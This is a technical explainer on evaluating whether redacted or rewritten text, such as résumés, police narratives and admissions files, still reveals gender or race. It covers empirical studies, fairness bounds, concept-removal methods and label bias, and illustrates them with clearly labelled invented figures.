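Names and pronouns are easy to find and remove, which defeats a guesser that relies on them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied résumés that contained neither. They had a language model write 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. A "Malay" résumé might list a kompang (traditional hand drum) ensemble, and a "male" one might list building custom PCs. They produced 4,000 variants this way and left the qualifications unchanged.

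The researchers tested 18 language models in hiring tasks and also had models guess the applicants' ethnicity and gender. Macro F1 was between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. To find out which details revealed these attributes, they removed one category of detail at a time and had Gemini 3 Flash guess again.

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity, macro F1 | Gender, macro F1 |
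|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25 for ethnicity and 0.50 for gender. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Gender depended on several weaker clues, each adding something to the others. We can't rank those clues from the table because the researchers removed them in one fixed order. Hobbies added 0.119 when everything else was already present, but they might have added far more if they had been added first.

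A model that guesses the sensitive attribute from job applications should therefore be able to combine weak clues and interpret them in their local context. A classifier's few hundred training applications may never mention a kompang ensemble, but a large language model's training data probably does. Tan and colleagues used only five sets of added details per group, so an evaluator who does train a classifier on these résumés should put all résumés with the same set in either the training data or the test data, not both.

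These scores are probably higher than real résumés would produce, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details and few real applicants fit a stereotype in all four categories. The experiment measures how well a guesser can do when the clues are present, but it doesn't measure how often real résumés contain them.

### Human readers

Tan and colleagues also showed 32 volunteers the same kinds of detail, one category at a time. With all four categories visible, the volunteers scored 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity, about as well as the models, so the stereotypes were obvious to people too.

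People are worse at guessing the attribute when the clues are faint. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) tested software that removed race-related details from felony reports for prosecutors in a large US county, in a pilot of about 400 cases. Privacy rules out outside readers, so a member of the research team read the redacted reports and estimated the probability that each involved a Black suspect. This reader had already seen unredacted reports from the county and had practised on 15 redacted ones with the answers supplied. The estimates had an AUC of 0.65. When the reader saw two reports at a time and had to pick the one with a Black suspect, the AUC was 0.70.

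A classifier trained on the redacted reports reached 0.75. The 95% intervals overlap (0.71 to 0.78 for the classifier, 0.64 to 0.76 for the reader's choices between pairs), so the classifier's lead could be due to chance. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a prosecutor noticing clues that their reader missed. A prosecutor with years of local experience might do better than one researcher, and testing several readers would at least show how much people differ.

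Human readers are most useful for checking whether the intended audience can still infer the sensitive attribute from the rewritten text. They are expensive, and using too few of them can make text that still reveals the attribute look safe.

### Facts that have to stay

Even a perfect redaction of those felony reports wouldn't bring the AUC down to 0.5, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged crime, and the racial mix of suspects in that county differed by type of crime. A model given only the alleged crime scored 0.63. This is the *floor*, the score a guesser can reach from facts the text must keep. The evaluator finds it by training a guesser on those facts alone.

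A model with access to the unredacted report and other case details scored 0.92, so redaction could remove at most 0.92 − 0.63 = 0.29. The reader's individual estimates imply that 0.65 − 0.63 = 0.02 of that remained, or about 7%. The choices between pairs imply 24%, and the retrained classifier's score implies 41%. The Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction*, a web page about the project, describes the result as "close to the theoretical limit", which fits the reader's scores much better than the classifier's.

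The 41% may be too high, though. Prosecutors also saw suspects' age and sex, the date, and flags such as gang involvement. The classifier used these too, but the model used to estimate the floor did not. If all of them have to stay, the true floor is probably higher than 0.63 and less than 41% of the removable signal remained.

The evaluator decides which facts the text has to keep for the task, and this judgement affects the result. Every fact counted in the floor makes the rewriting look better, so the evaluator should list those facts before scoring anything.

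### Race-blind charging in California

A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police narrative without names, explicit mentions of race, or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested the rule and bc2, a program they built to carry it out. bc2 removes everything the law lists, plus locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

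The researchers first checked whether bc2 removes what it should. They used a language model to look for anything bc2 had missed in 1,067 long narratives, then corrected its findings with a sample of human judgements. Counting a narrative even if bc2 had missed only one name, they estimated that 3.3% still contained something the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove, and 6.7% contained something on bc2's longer list.

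A flawless redaction could still leave race easy to guess, so they ran a second test on 1,445 reports from 36 states, each with one arrestee. It worked as follows:

1. The language model Grok 4.3 read each *unredacted* narrative and looked for many kinds of clue, including names, clothing, vehicles, neighbourhoods and ways of speaking.
2. For each kind it found, it gave a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly those clues pointed to a non-White arrestee.
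3. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict from the scores whether the arrestee was non-White, testing it on each report after training on all the others.
4. They repeated this without the scores for names, skin tone and explicit mentions of race, to imitate the legal redaction, and then also without those for locations, hairstyles and eye colour, to imitate bc2.
5. For the floor, they kept only county demographics, the alleged offences and a few features of the narrative's structure.

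They calculated the AUC within each county and averaged the results, because a prosecutor always knows the county.

| Information available | Within-county AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| After the legally required redaction | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| After the wider redaction | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Baseline facts only | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

Walia and colleagues report that the wider redaction removes 43.1% of the signal that the law leaves behind. The table gives nearly the same figure if the signal starts at the floor:

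(0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529) = 0.075 / 0.173 ≈ 43%

The reduction would be 37% if measured from 0.5 instead. The legal redaction removes about 41% of the full report's signal above the floor, and the wider redaction removes another 26%, leaving about a third.

The percentage is much too uncertain to report to a decimal place. The researchers give no interval for it, and the floor alone could be anywhere from 0.501 to 0.587. With the other two scores unchanged, those limits would give percentages of 37% and 65%.

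None of these scores comes from guessing race from redacted text. Removing a score simulates a redaction that never misses anything, and bc2 does miss things. Grok also read the whole narrative each time, so an arrestee's name may have influenced its score for clothing despite instructions to the contrary. That would overstate how much signal survives. But the method also misses clues that redaction itself creates. For example, bc2 is instructed to translate foreign speech and mark it as translated, so a prosecutor can infer that someone spoke another language. It is hard to say which error is larger, but running a retrained guesser and a prompted model on bc2's actual output would help settle it.

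However, a model trained on so few reports might have guessed poorly. As a check, the researchers trained a second model on embeddings of the unredacted narratives, names included, and it scored only 0.673, below the 0.702 the first model reached without names. They attribute the low score to the small sample. A low score from this second model on redacted reports would have reflected the model's weakness more than the effect of the redaction. They also chose Grok because most of the other models they tried tended not to assign anyone a high probability of belonging to a particular race.

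The audit measures how predictable race is, not whether prosecutors can still make sound charging decisions. Its appendices don't test this either. They cover the software, its use in California, the preparation of the data and the prompts. The closest they come is a count of reviews that prosecutors couldn't complete. Prosecutors in Monterey County gave "redacted narrative hard to read" as a reason 418 times in 9,119 referred cases, while those in Contra Costa gave it 41 times in 17,933. Walia and colleagues mention a recently completed randomised trial of how race-blind charging affects decisions, but give no results. It is probably the trial registered as *Blind Justice* (2023) in the AEA RCT Registry.

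The 2021 pilot gave a rough measure of how well reports redacted by the earlier software predicted the charging decision. Prosecutors made a preliminary decision from the redacted report and a final one after seeing all the evidence. The two agreed in 272 of 416 cases, or 65%, while always predicting "charge" would have matched 57% of the final decisions. But the final review included photographs, video and later reports, and nobody recorded a preliminary decision from an unredacted report, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements the redaction caused.

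### What to report

Suppose the evaluator runs all four guessers on the lightly rewritten applications and gets these made-up results. The rewriting has to keep two facts, the job and whether the applicant has five years' experience. The human readers saw 200 applications, and the other guessers saw all 2,000.

| Guesser | Accuracy on gender | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesser on the originals | 96% | 95–97% |
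| Fixed guesser | 57% | 55–59% |
| Retrained guesser | 71% | 69–73% |
| Prompted language model | 66% | 64–68% |
| Human readers | 62% | 55–69% |
| Job and experience only (floor) | 55% | 53–57% |

The report should lead with the strongest guesser's score, alongside the floor and the uncertainty. Here that score is 71%, which means that (71 − 55) / (96 − 55), or about 39%, of the removable gender signal is still in the text. Running only the fixed guesser would have given an estimate of 5%. Of the 71 points, 62 are unavoidable as long as a classifier can predict this employer's decisions with 90% accuracy, but the other nine are avoidable.

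The highest of several guessers' scores tends to be inflated by chance, especially in small samples. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the strongest guesser on one set of applications and scoring it on another. The report should also name each guesser, since a better one might recover more of the sensitive attribute, and state whether each had access to the rewriting rule.

For the invented employer, light rewriting kept about 95% of the outcome signal. The strongest of four guessers, a classifier retrained on rewritten applications, identified gender with 71% accuracy (95% interval 69–73%). Accuracy was 96% before rewriting and 55% from the job and experience alone.

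## What high or low outcome accuracy says about proxies

A classifier predicts the invented employer's decisions from the lightly rewritten applications with 90% accuracy. The applications must therefore still contain some information about gender, even if nobody has tried to predict gender from them. The employer invited 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so a classifier that couldn't tell men from women would get more than 10% of the decisions wrong.

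### The base-rate bound

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on a classifier's errors when its input hides the sensitive attribute. The paper discusses numerical representations of people, but the proof applies to anything a classifier can read, including text.

Suppose the rewritten text hides gender completely. Predictions made from the text alone can't depend on gender either, so the classifier predicts "invited" for the same share of men as of women. Call that share q. The proof has three steps:

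1. If the classifier picks too few or too many people in a group, it must make mistakes there. The employer invited 600 of the 1,000 men, so a classifier that picks only 450 men misses at least 150 of them. In general, the error rate is at least |0.60 − q| among men and at least |0.30 − q| among women.
2. The share q can't be close to both 0.60 and 0.30. If it lies between them, its distances from the two add up to exactly 0.30. If it lies outside them, the distances add up to more.
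3. The error rates are at least as large as those distances, so they also add up to at least 0.30, the base-rate gap:

error among men + error among women ≥ |0.60 − q| + |q − 0.30| ≥ 0.30

The employer has equal numbers of men and women, so the overall error rate is the average of the error rates for men and women, which is at least 15%. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 85% once the text fully hides gender. Such a text can keep at most 30 of the original 37 points above chance, or about 81%. Heavy rewriting kept 27 points, which is 90% of that maximum but only 73% of the original 37.

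The 85% depends on the groups being the same size. With 1,800 men and 200 women and the invitation rates unchanged, a classifier could pick 60% of each group, get every man right and be wrong about only 60 women, or 30% of them. Its overall accuracy would be 97%. Zhao and Gordon state their result as a sum of the two groups' error rates because overall accuracy can hide a large error in a small group.

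### What 90% and 82% imply

The same argument works when the text hides gender only partly. If the shares of men and women predicted as "invited" differ by D, the classifier can reproduce that much of the base-rate gap without making mistakes:

error among men + error among women ≥ 0.30 − D

Light rewriting gives 90% accuracy, so the two error rates add up to 0.20 and D is at least 0.10. Guessing gender from the predictions, as before, gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + D)/2, which is at least 55%. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, measure an attacker's success by a difference like D, because an attacker gains nothing on it by always naming the larger group.

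The guessers in the previous section did better than the minimum of 55%, which would be reached only if every mistake narrowed the gap between men and women, with the classifier rejecting 100 men whom the employer invited and picking 100 women whom the employer rejected. The 62% in that section depends on mistakes being equally common in every group. Without that assumption, 90% accuracy guarantees only 55%. An evaluator who has the predictions can count how many men and women the classifier picked, so the bound is more useful for reading a published result that gives only an accuracy and two base rates.

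Outcome accuracy after heavy rewriting is 82%, which is below the 85% limit, so the bound can't show whether the text hides gender. The text might hide it completely. But if the classifier's mistakes are equally common in every group, it picks about 56% of the men and 37% of the women, and gender can be inferred from its predictions with about 60% accuracy. Only the attribute test can distinguish these cases.

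If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero, so it forces no loss of accuracy, but high accuracy is then no sign of leakage either. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists other ways the attribute can survive in data that is useful for a task, including through features that help with the task and patterns in the population. Notes that still predict kidney failure well might hide the patient's sex or state it outright.

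High retained accuracy can therefore result from very different rewrites. The rewriter may have kept the qualifications and removed the proxies, or kept both. It may even have added its own verdict.

### Losses that the bound doesn't predict

Accuracy can fall by more than the base-rate gap requires. One reason is that the information in a real application doesn't always determine the decision. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, calculated the lowest possible error when a classifier must pick the same share of each group and some outcomes are unpredictable. They start from the probabilities that the best possible classifier would give to the people in each group, then find the way to turn these into yes-or-no predictions that makes the fewest errors while giving each group the same share of "yes".

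In this setting, requiring equal selection rates can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose an employer invites half the men and half the women, and the men's applications fully determine the decision. Among the women, 80% have applications that imply a 60% chance of an invitation, and the other 20% have a 10% chance. The most accurate classifier picks exactly the men who are invited and every woman with a 60% chance. It is wrong about 34% of the women, or 17% of all applicants. If it must pick equal shares of men and women, it does best by picking half of each. It is then wrong about 40% of the women, or 20% of all applicants, so its accuracy falls by three percentage points.

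A text with too few facts can lose far more of its ability to predict the outcome. For example, if a rewriter knows only whether the applicant took a career break, and breaks are more common among women, any output that is more likely after a break will go to women more often than to men and so reveal gender. The rewriter can hide gender completely only by producing the same output, or the same random mix of outputs, for everyone, which leaves nothing to predict the decision from, even if the base-rate gap is tiny. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, prove this for data with as many possible records as attribute values and an invertible table of probabilities linking them. They also show that tolerating a small leak can make more useful output possible. Real applications contain many more facts than there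 are genders, which gives a rewriter room to keep combinations of facts whose gender signals cancel out.

Training can also go wrong. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They also trained an adversary to predict gender from the network's internal numbers, and varied how much weight the network's training gave to preventing this.

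| Weight on resisting the adversary | Overall error | Error among men + error among women | Difference in predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the difference between men and women and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed the difference. Always predicting a low income would be wrong about 24.6% of the time, so the retained outcome signal was roughly 90% at a weight of 5 and 50% at a weight of 50. The bound did not require any of this loss, because the two error rates already added up to 0.275 without an adversary, which is more than the base-rate gap of 0.197.

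### Finding the cause of a low score

A low outcome score after rewriting has three common causes. The classifier may have been relying on gender and its proxies to predict the outcome, the rewriting may have destroyed relevant content, or the classifier may be failing to use the relevant content that remains. Several quick checks help distinguish these causes.

An *attribute-only baseline* predicts the outcome from gender alone. For the invented employer it scores 65%, 10 points above chance, so a classifier could have gained something from gender. But the classifier may not have done so, and hiding gender wouldn't necessarily lower its accuracy by 10 points. If differences in the applications already account for the employer inviting more men, gender adds little to them. Gender can also matter more than its baseline suggests. For example, an employer might reward "assertive" in men's applications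 and penalise it in women's. Gender could then improve predictions when combined with the text, even if it were useless alone.

A *within-group check* calculates the outcome AUC separately for men and for women. Knowing gender can't help rank applicants within a group because everyone in it has the same gender. If the rewritten text ranks applicants within each group as well as the original did, the lost accuracy probably came from differences between the groups. A classifier could rank applicants perfectly within each group, with an AUC of 1 in both, and still be only 85% accurate because it has to use the same cut-off for men and women.

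The evaluator can also give the classifier each applicant's gender alongside the rewritten text, as a test only and not as a proposal for how the employer should decide. If accuracy recovers, the rewriting removed gender information but kept the other evidence.

Retraining the classifier or trying a different kind addresses the remaining cause. Each of the three made-up sets of results below could account for the 82% for heavy rewriting.

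| | Original | Gender signal removed | Qualifications removed | Classifier failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Average AUC within each group | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy with gender as an extra input | 92% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the best retrained classifier | 92% | 83% | 83% | 90% |

The bound in the last column applies to every possible classifier, so if any classifier reaches 90% accuracy on held-out rewritten applications, the text doesn't fully hide gender, even if the original classifier did poorly.

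### Limits of the within-group check

Proxies for gender can vary among people of the same gender. Some men take career breaks, and some use the phrase "people manager" in their applications. If the employer marked men down for these things too, deleting them makes it harder to predict which men it invited, so the AUC among men falls even though the rewriter removed only proxies. A stable within-group AUC is therefore good evidence that the relevant content survived, but a falling one isn't proof that the rewriter removed qualifications. Reading the applications whose predictions changed most is often the quickest way to check whether it did.

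AUC also doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low. A classifier could underestimate every woman's chances by the same amount and still rank the women in the right order, so the evaluator should also report the share of each group that the classifier selects.

The groups may also be too small to measure the AUC precisely. The invented employer invited 300 women and rejected 700, which gives an AUC of 0.90 a margin of roughly ±0.02. With a tenth as many applications, the margin would be about ±0.08, and the evaluator couldn't reliably tell 0.90 from 0.96. The AUC among women also measures only how well the text predicts which women the employer invited, not whether its decisions were fair.

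### Classifiers that use gender without needing it

A classifier can use gender even when the qualifications are enough to predict the outcome. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for a simple kind of classifier. In their setting, one part of a text's representation contains everything needed for the task and a separate part contains the sensitive attribute, so a classifier could get every training example right from the task part alone.

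The classifier still uses the attribute because training maximizes the margin between the classes, which depends on the examples closest to the dividing line. Suppose that, among these borderline applicants, the invited ones are mostly men and the rejected ones mostly women. Giving gender a little weight moves them further from the line and widens the margin, so the trained classifier includes gender even though its accuracy on the training data was already 100%.

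A high score on the original applications is therefore no evidence that the outcome classifier used only qualifications. Conversely, a classifier trained to guess gender will pick up features that matter for the task, so a method that deletes whatever the gender classifier uses can delete qualifications. For example, if most of the nurses in the data are women, the word "nurse" helps predict gender, and a rewriter that removes such clues will remove the applicant's profession.

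Kumar and colleagues tested this on three sets of real texts. They trained classifiers only on examples with the same value of the attribute, such as tweets by people of one gender, so the classifiers couldn't learn to use it. Then they applied a removal method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to guess the attribute and deletes the direction it used. Removing an attribute that a classifier doesn't use should not change its accuracy. But when the attribute and the outcome were correlated in the data given to the removal method, accuracy eventually fell to chance on one task and fell below 60% on both Twitter tasks. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore doesn't prove that a model was relying on the attribute, although researchers sometimes treat it as proof.

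Stopping the removal early isn't a safe alternative. On artificial texts built for the study, the method at first mixed the attribute into the task features, and the classifier depended on the attribute more than before. The experiments altered embeddings, not readable text, so rewriting may do a different amount of damage, but the same cause applies wherever a gender classifier decides which words to remove.

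Kumar and colleagues propose a score for how much a classifier leans on the attribute, which looks only at people who break the usual pattern. For the invented employer, these are the 300 invited women and the 400 rejected men. A second classifier, trained on applicants of one gender, provides the comparison:

spuriousness score = |1 − (accuracy on these people / accuracy of the comparison classifier on them)|

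If the ordinary classifier labels 87% of the 700 correctly and the comparison classifier labels 92% correctly, the score is |1 − 0.87/0.92| ≈ 0.05. A score of zero means the two are equally accurate. But the comparison classifier has less training data, and one trained only on men may do badly on women for reasons unrelated to bias.

### Removing gender while keeping the profession

Could a removal method protect the outcome deliberately? Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, built one called SPLICE. It works on embeddings, and like earlier methods it makes sure that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. With x for the embedding, z for gender, y for the profession and P for the matrix that transforms each embedding, it imposes two conditions:

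- P Cov(x, z) = 0, which removes every linear trace of gender
- P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y), which leaves the linear relationship with the profession exactly as it was

Of the transformations that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the embeddings least. In two dimensions, it moves each point along the gender direction until the point reaches the line that represents the profession. The method needs profession labels to find that line, so an evaluator has to score it on people whose labels weren't used to fit it.

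Two older methods, LEACE and SAL, impose only the gender condition. Holstege and colleagues compared them with SPLICE on predicting from short online biographies whether the person was a professor. They made profession and gender match in 90% of the training examples. LEACE left 7% of the squared size of the covariance with the profession, SAL left 0.1%, and SPLICE left all of it. After they retrained the classifier's final layer, SPLICE gave the highest accuracy on test biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

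Holstege and colleagues also prove that all three methods lead to identical predictions if someone retrains an ordinary linear classifier without *regularization*, a penalty that discourages large weights. Each method's output can be converted into the others' by a reversible linear step, so all three contain the same linear information. SAL had shrunk the evidence about the profession to very small numbers rather than destroying 99.9% of it. A classifier needs large weights to use such small numbers, and the penalty prevented that.

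The full set of biographies, with 28 professions, shows how much a fixed classifier can exaggerate a loss.

| Method | Accuracy, final layer not retrained | Accuracy, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| SAL | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 81.6% |

Retraining the classifier removes SAL's three-point loss, so the loss came from the classifier and not from missing content. Gender and profession were less closely linked here than in the professor experiment, which may be why SPLICE had no advantage. The methods also only slightly narrowed the average gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions, from 14.2 points with the original embeddings to about 13 after removal and retraining.

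### How much weight a proxy deserves

A classifier may give a proxy the wrong weight even when using it is justified. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this with four language models in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (first posted in August 2026 as *Proxy reliance in large language model decisions is uncalibrated to predictive evidence*). They gave each model the records of two simulated patients and asked it to choose the one at higher risk. Some fields in the records determined the risk, and others were proxies that varied with group membership, which the model was not shown.

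To measure how much a model relied on the proxies, Wu and Xiao regenerated one patient's proxies as if the patient belonged to the other group, kept everything else the same, and recorded how much more or less often the model chose that patient. They compared the result with those of a predictor that used the true rule and a linear regression fitted to the 80 labelled examples in the model's prompt.

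The models relied on the proxies even when the proxies carried no information about risk, while the regression did not. The researchers then made the proxies progressively more informative, until they accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The models' reliance hardly depended on how informative the proxies were, and it grew far less than the regression's.

The models relied on a proxy partly because of how its values were presented. They relied on it more when the researchers labelled the values "level 1" to "level 4" than when the same values had arbitrary two-letter codes. All four models showed this difference, though DeepSeek's was within the margin of error. The models seem to treat a rising scale as rising need, whatever it measures. A rewriter that replaces a neighbourhood's name with "income band 2" might therefore hide the place but make the proxy more influential.

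Accuracy was a poor indicator of reliance. In one comparison, two sets of examples led to similar error rates, 27.3% and 25.8%, but reliance was +10.1 points with one set and −8.1 points with the other. The same change of proxies therefore made the model favour the patient with one set and disfavour the patient with the other. In another condition, the models' accuracy differed by only about 2 points, while their reliance differed by 16.7 points.

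These records were simulated and made of separate fields, so proxies in two pages of prose may behave differently. Still, the method transfers easily. An evaluator can change one proxy in a set of applications, measure how far the predicted chance of an invitation moves, and compare that with how far a regression on past decisions would move it. Wu and Xiao point out that the method doesn't require deciding whether the proxy should count at all.

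### Facts that are relevant and reveal gender

Somebody has to decide that before rewriting starts, because many facts are both relevant to the job and correlated with gender. Three invented examples illustrate the difficulty. The gender column gives the balanced accuracy of guessing gender from that fact alone, and the last column gives how much within-group AUC falls when the rewriter removes the fact.

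| Fact in the application | Men | Women | Accuracy on gender | Fall in within-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years' relevant experience | 52% | 48% | 52% | 0.06 |
| Career break | 5% | 30% | 62.5% | 0.00 |
| Led a team of engineers | 40% | 15% | 62.5% | 0.04 |

Experience reveals almost nothing about gender and helps a lot to predict whom the employer invited, so it should stay. The career break reveals gender and doesn't help with that prediction, so there is little reason to keep it. People disagree about whether to keep facts like leading a team of engineers.

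One reason to remove any mention of an applicant's experience leading teams is that the rewritten text is supposed to keep the applicant anonymous. A recruiter who sees that experience can better guess the applicant's gender, and several such facts together may leave little doubt. Men may also have led more teams because earlier employers preferred to promote men, and a new employer that rewards the experience passes the advantage on. Work by Kumar and colleagues and by Wu and Xiao adds the practical argument that a model may give such a fact more weight than its relevance justifies.

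Leading a team is evidence of being able to lead one, which is a reason to keep the fact in. Of the 1,000 women, 150 have led a team, and deleting that removes something that distinguishes them from other applicants, including men who haven't. Holstege and colleagues make a similar point about software that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing every trace of gender can make the software worse at its job of recognising professions.

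Part of the disagreement is about what counts as fair. If the classifier must pick equal shares of men and women, it can't be more than 85% accurate at this employer. That limit doesn't apply if it only has to be equally accurate for both, because a perfect classifier would meet that standard whatever the base rates. Accuracy results can show how much each standard limits accuracy, but not which standard is right.

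Keeping the fact seems the better default when the job involves leading engineers and the employer can say so before seeing any scores. The argument for removing it is stronger when it only happened to predict past decisions. Often the rewrite can generalise the fact instead, as in "led a team of eight", which keeps the leadership but omits the engineers. The evaluator can run the within-group check and the retrained gender guesser on the text with the fact intact, generalised and deleted, then show the employer the measured trade-offs.

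## When the outcome label is itself biased

The tests so far have used the invented employer's decisions as the right answers. If the employer invited some men because they were men, a classifier that predicts those decisions perfectly will also favour men. The decisions would then have *label bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and what it is supposed to measure that is related to group. Here, the recorded outcome is who got an interview, but it is supposed to measure who was suitable for the job.

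### How accuracy can reward discrimination

Suppose 450 of the 1,000 men and 450 of the 1,000 women were suitable. The employer rejected 150 suitable women whose applications mentioned a women's network, and invited 150 unsuitable men whose applications mentioned a men's sports club. It decided correctly on everyone else. The totals are still the usual 600 invitations for men and 300 for women, but 300 of the 2,000 decisions were wrong.

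Light rewriting leaves in the mentions of networks and clubs, so a classifier can learn the employer's habits from them. Suppose heavy rewriting removes every trace of gender and keeps nearly all the evidence of suitability. A classifier then does best by predicting an invitation for everyone who looks suitable, because the employer invited 750 of the 900 suitable applicants and only 150 of the other 1,100.

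| Applications | Matches the employer's decision | Right about suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 79% |
| Light rewriting | 90% | 78% |
| Heavy rewriting | 82% | 96% |

The 78% assumes that the classifier matches the employer's good and bad decisions equally often. The classifier is right about suitability when it matches a good decision or differs from a bad one, which happens 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 ≈ 78% of the time. The same calculation converts the 96% to the 82%. Even a classifier that judged suitability perfectly would match only 85% of the decisions, which is the limit that the base-rate gap sets for any text that hides gender.

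The employer can see only the middle column, where heavy rewriting looks like the worst choice. Cofone (2025) argues more generally in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is always measured against the variable someone chose to predict.

Real hiring records have this problem. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used a field experiment that sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 US job openings. Applicants of different ages had comparable skills, so fair employers should have called them back equally often, but employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. A classifier that prefers young applicants can therefore look more accurate on these labels.

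Sariola and colleagues also tested a common remedy, which deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until the callback rates match. The resulting classifiers seemed fair when judged against the employers' decisions, but showed a disparity of roughly 10% between the age groups once the researchers corrected the test labels for estimated discrimination. The correction flips the decisions that were most likely determined by age until both groups have equal callback rates. Equal rates make sense as a target in an experiment that equalised skill, but skill may differ between the groups in ordinary applications.

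Hiding the attribute doesn't always solve the problem, either. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, took student records with little difference between the sexes, lowered one sex's results by a known amount, and trained models on the altered labels. In one dataset, they lowered the results of men, who made up 82% of the students. Models trained without data on sex did well on the altered labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. This is probably because most of the altered labels were too low, and without data on sex the models learned to underrate everyone. Heavy rewriting does well in the invented example partly because most suitable women still got invitations.

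### Admissions scores with a known advantage for men

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied label bias in 1,112 real applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth and made biased labels from them:

- for a man, biased score = true score + Z
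- for a woman, biased score = true score − Z

Z is a random amount with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers raised b from 0 to 2.5. When b is 1, men gain a point on average and women lose one.

They converted the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which they call "black-box" because no single number in them has a clear meaning. They trained a linear model to predict the biased scores from these embeddings and some structured data, with no field for gender. They then "admitted" the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. As b rose, the share of women among those admitted fell, reaching almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted group fell too, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

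To find out how a model inherits this bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. They define the model's bias as the average prediction for the male versions minus the average for the female ones, and prove that:

model's bias = baseline bias + (men's label advantage × shift in apparent gender)

The baseline bias is what a model trained on the true scores would have. Men's label advantage is 2b, because men gain b and women lose b. The shift in apparent gender is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man rises when the female version is replaced by the male one. It was 0.91 for these embeddings, and the baseline was −0.64, so for b = 1:

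model's bias = −0.64 + (2 × 1 × 0.91) = −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.18

The same application would score 1.18 points higher in its male version, and the model inherited 1.82 points from the labels. With a different embedding model, this difference was 0.67 points, which would reduce the inherited part to 1.34. The formula assumes that gender is the only thing in the application that affects the label bias.

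The negative baseline means that a model trained on the true scores favoured the female versions, although the estimate is rough (±0.56). The officers themselves don't seem to have favoured women, since the researchers found no significant difference between the scores of men and women with similar qualifications. The researchers suggest that the embeddings miss some qualifications that are more common among women, so the model uses gender as a substitute. They offer the same possible explanation for why an Amazon hiring tool penalised the word "women's", which people usually blame on biased hiring data.

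The researchers also tried redaction, replacing names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". Finally, they worked with admissions staff to define 396 relevant measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in a given sector and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. Language models filled in these measures from the documents to produce what the researchers call *rubric embeddings*. The researchers tested how well a model could predict gender from each kind of feature.

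| Features | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original text | 99.6% ± 0.3 |
| Embeddings of the redacted text | 81.3% ± 2.6 |
| Expert-defined measures | 61.7% ± 3.6 |

Redacted text automatically passes the test that compares male and female versions, because redaction makes the two versions identical. The shift in apparent gender and the measured bias are therefore both zero. But real men and women still write different applications, and a model can use those differences to reproduce label bias. The same algebra applies to real applicants. Suppose a model reading redacted text gives men a 65% average probability of being male and women 35%. With b = 1, the labels would add 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 points to the gap between men's and women's predictions.

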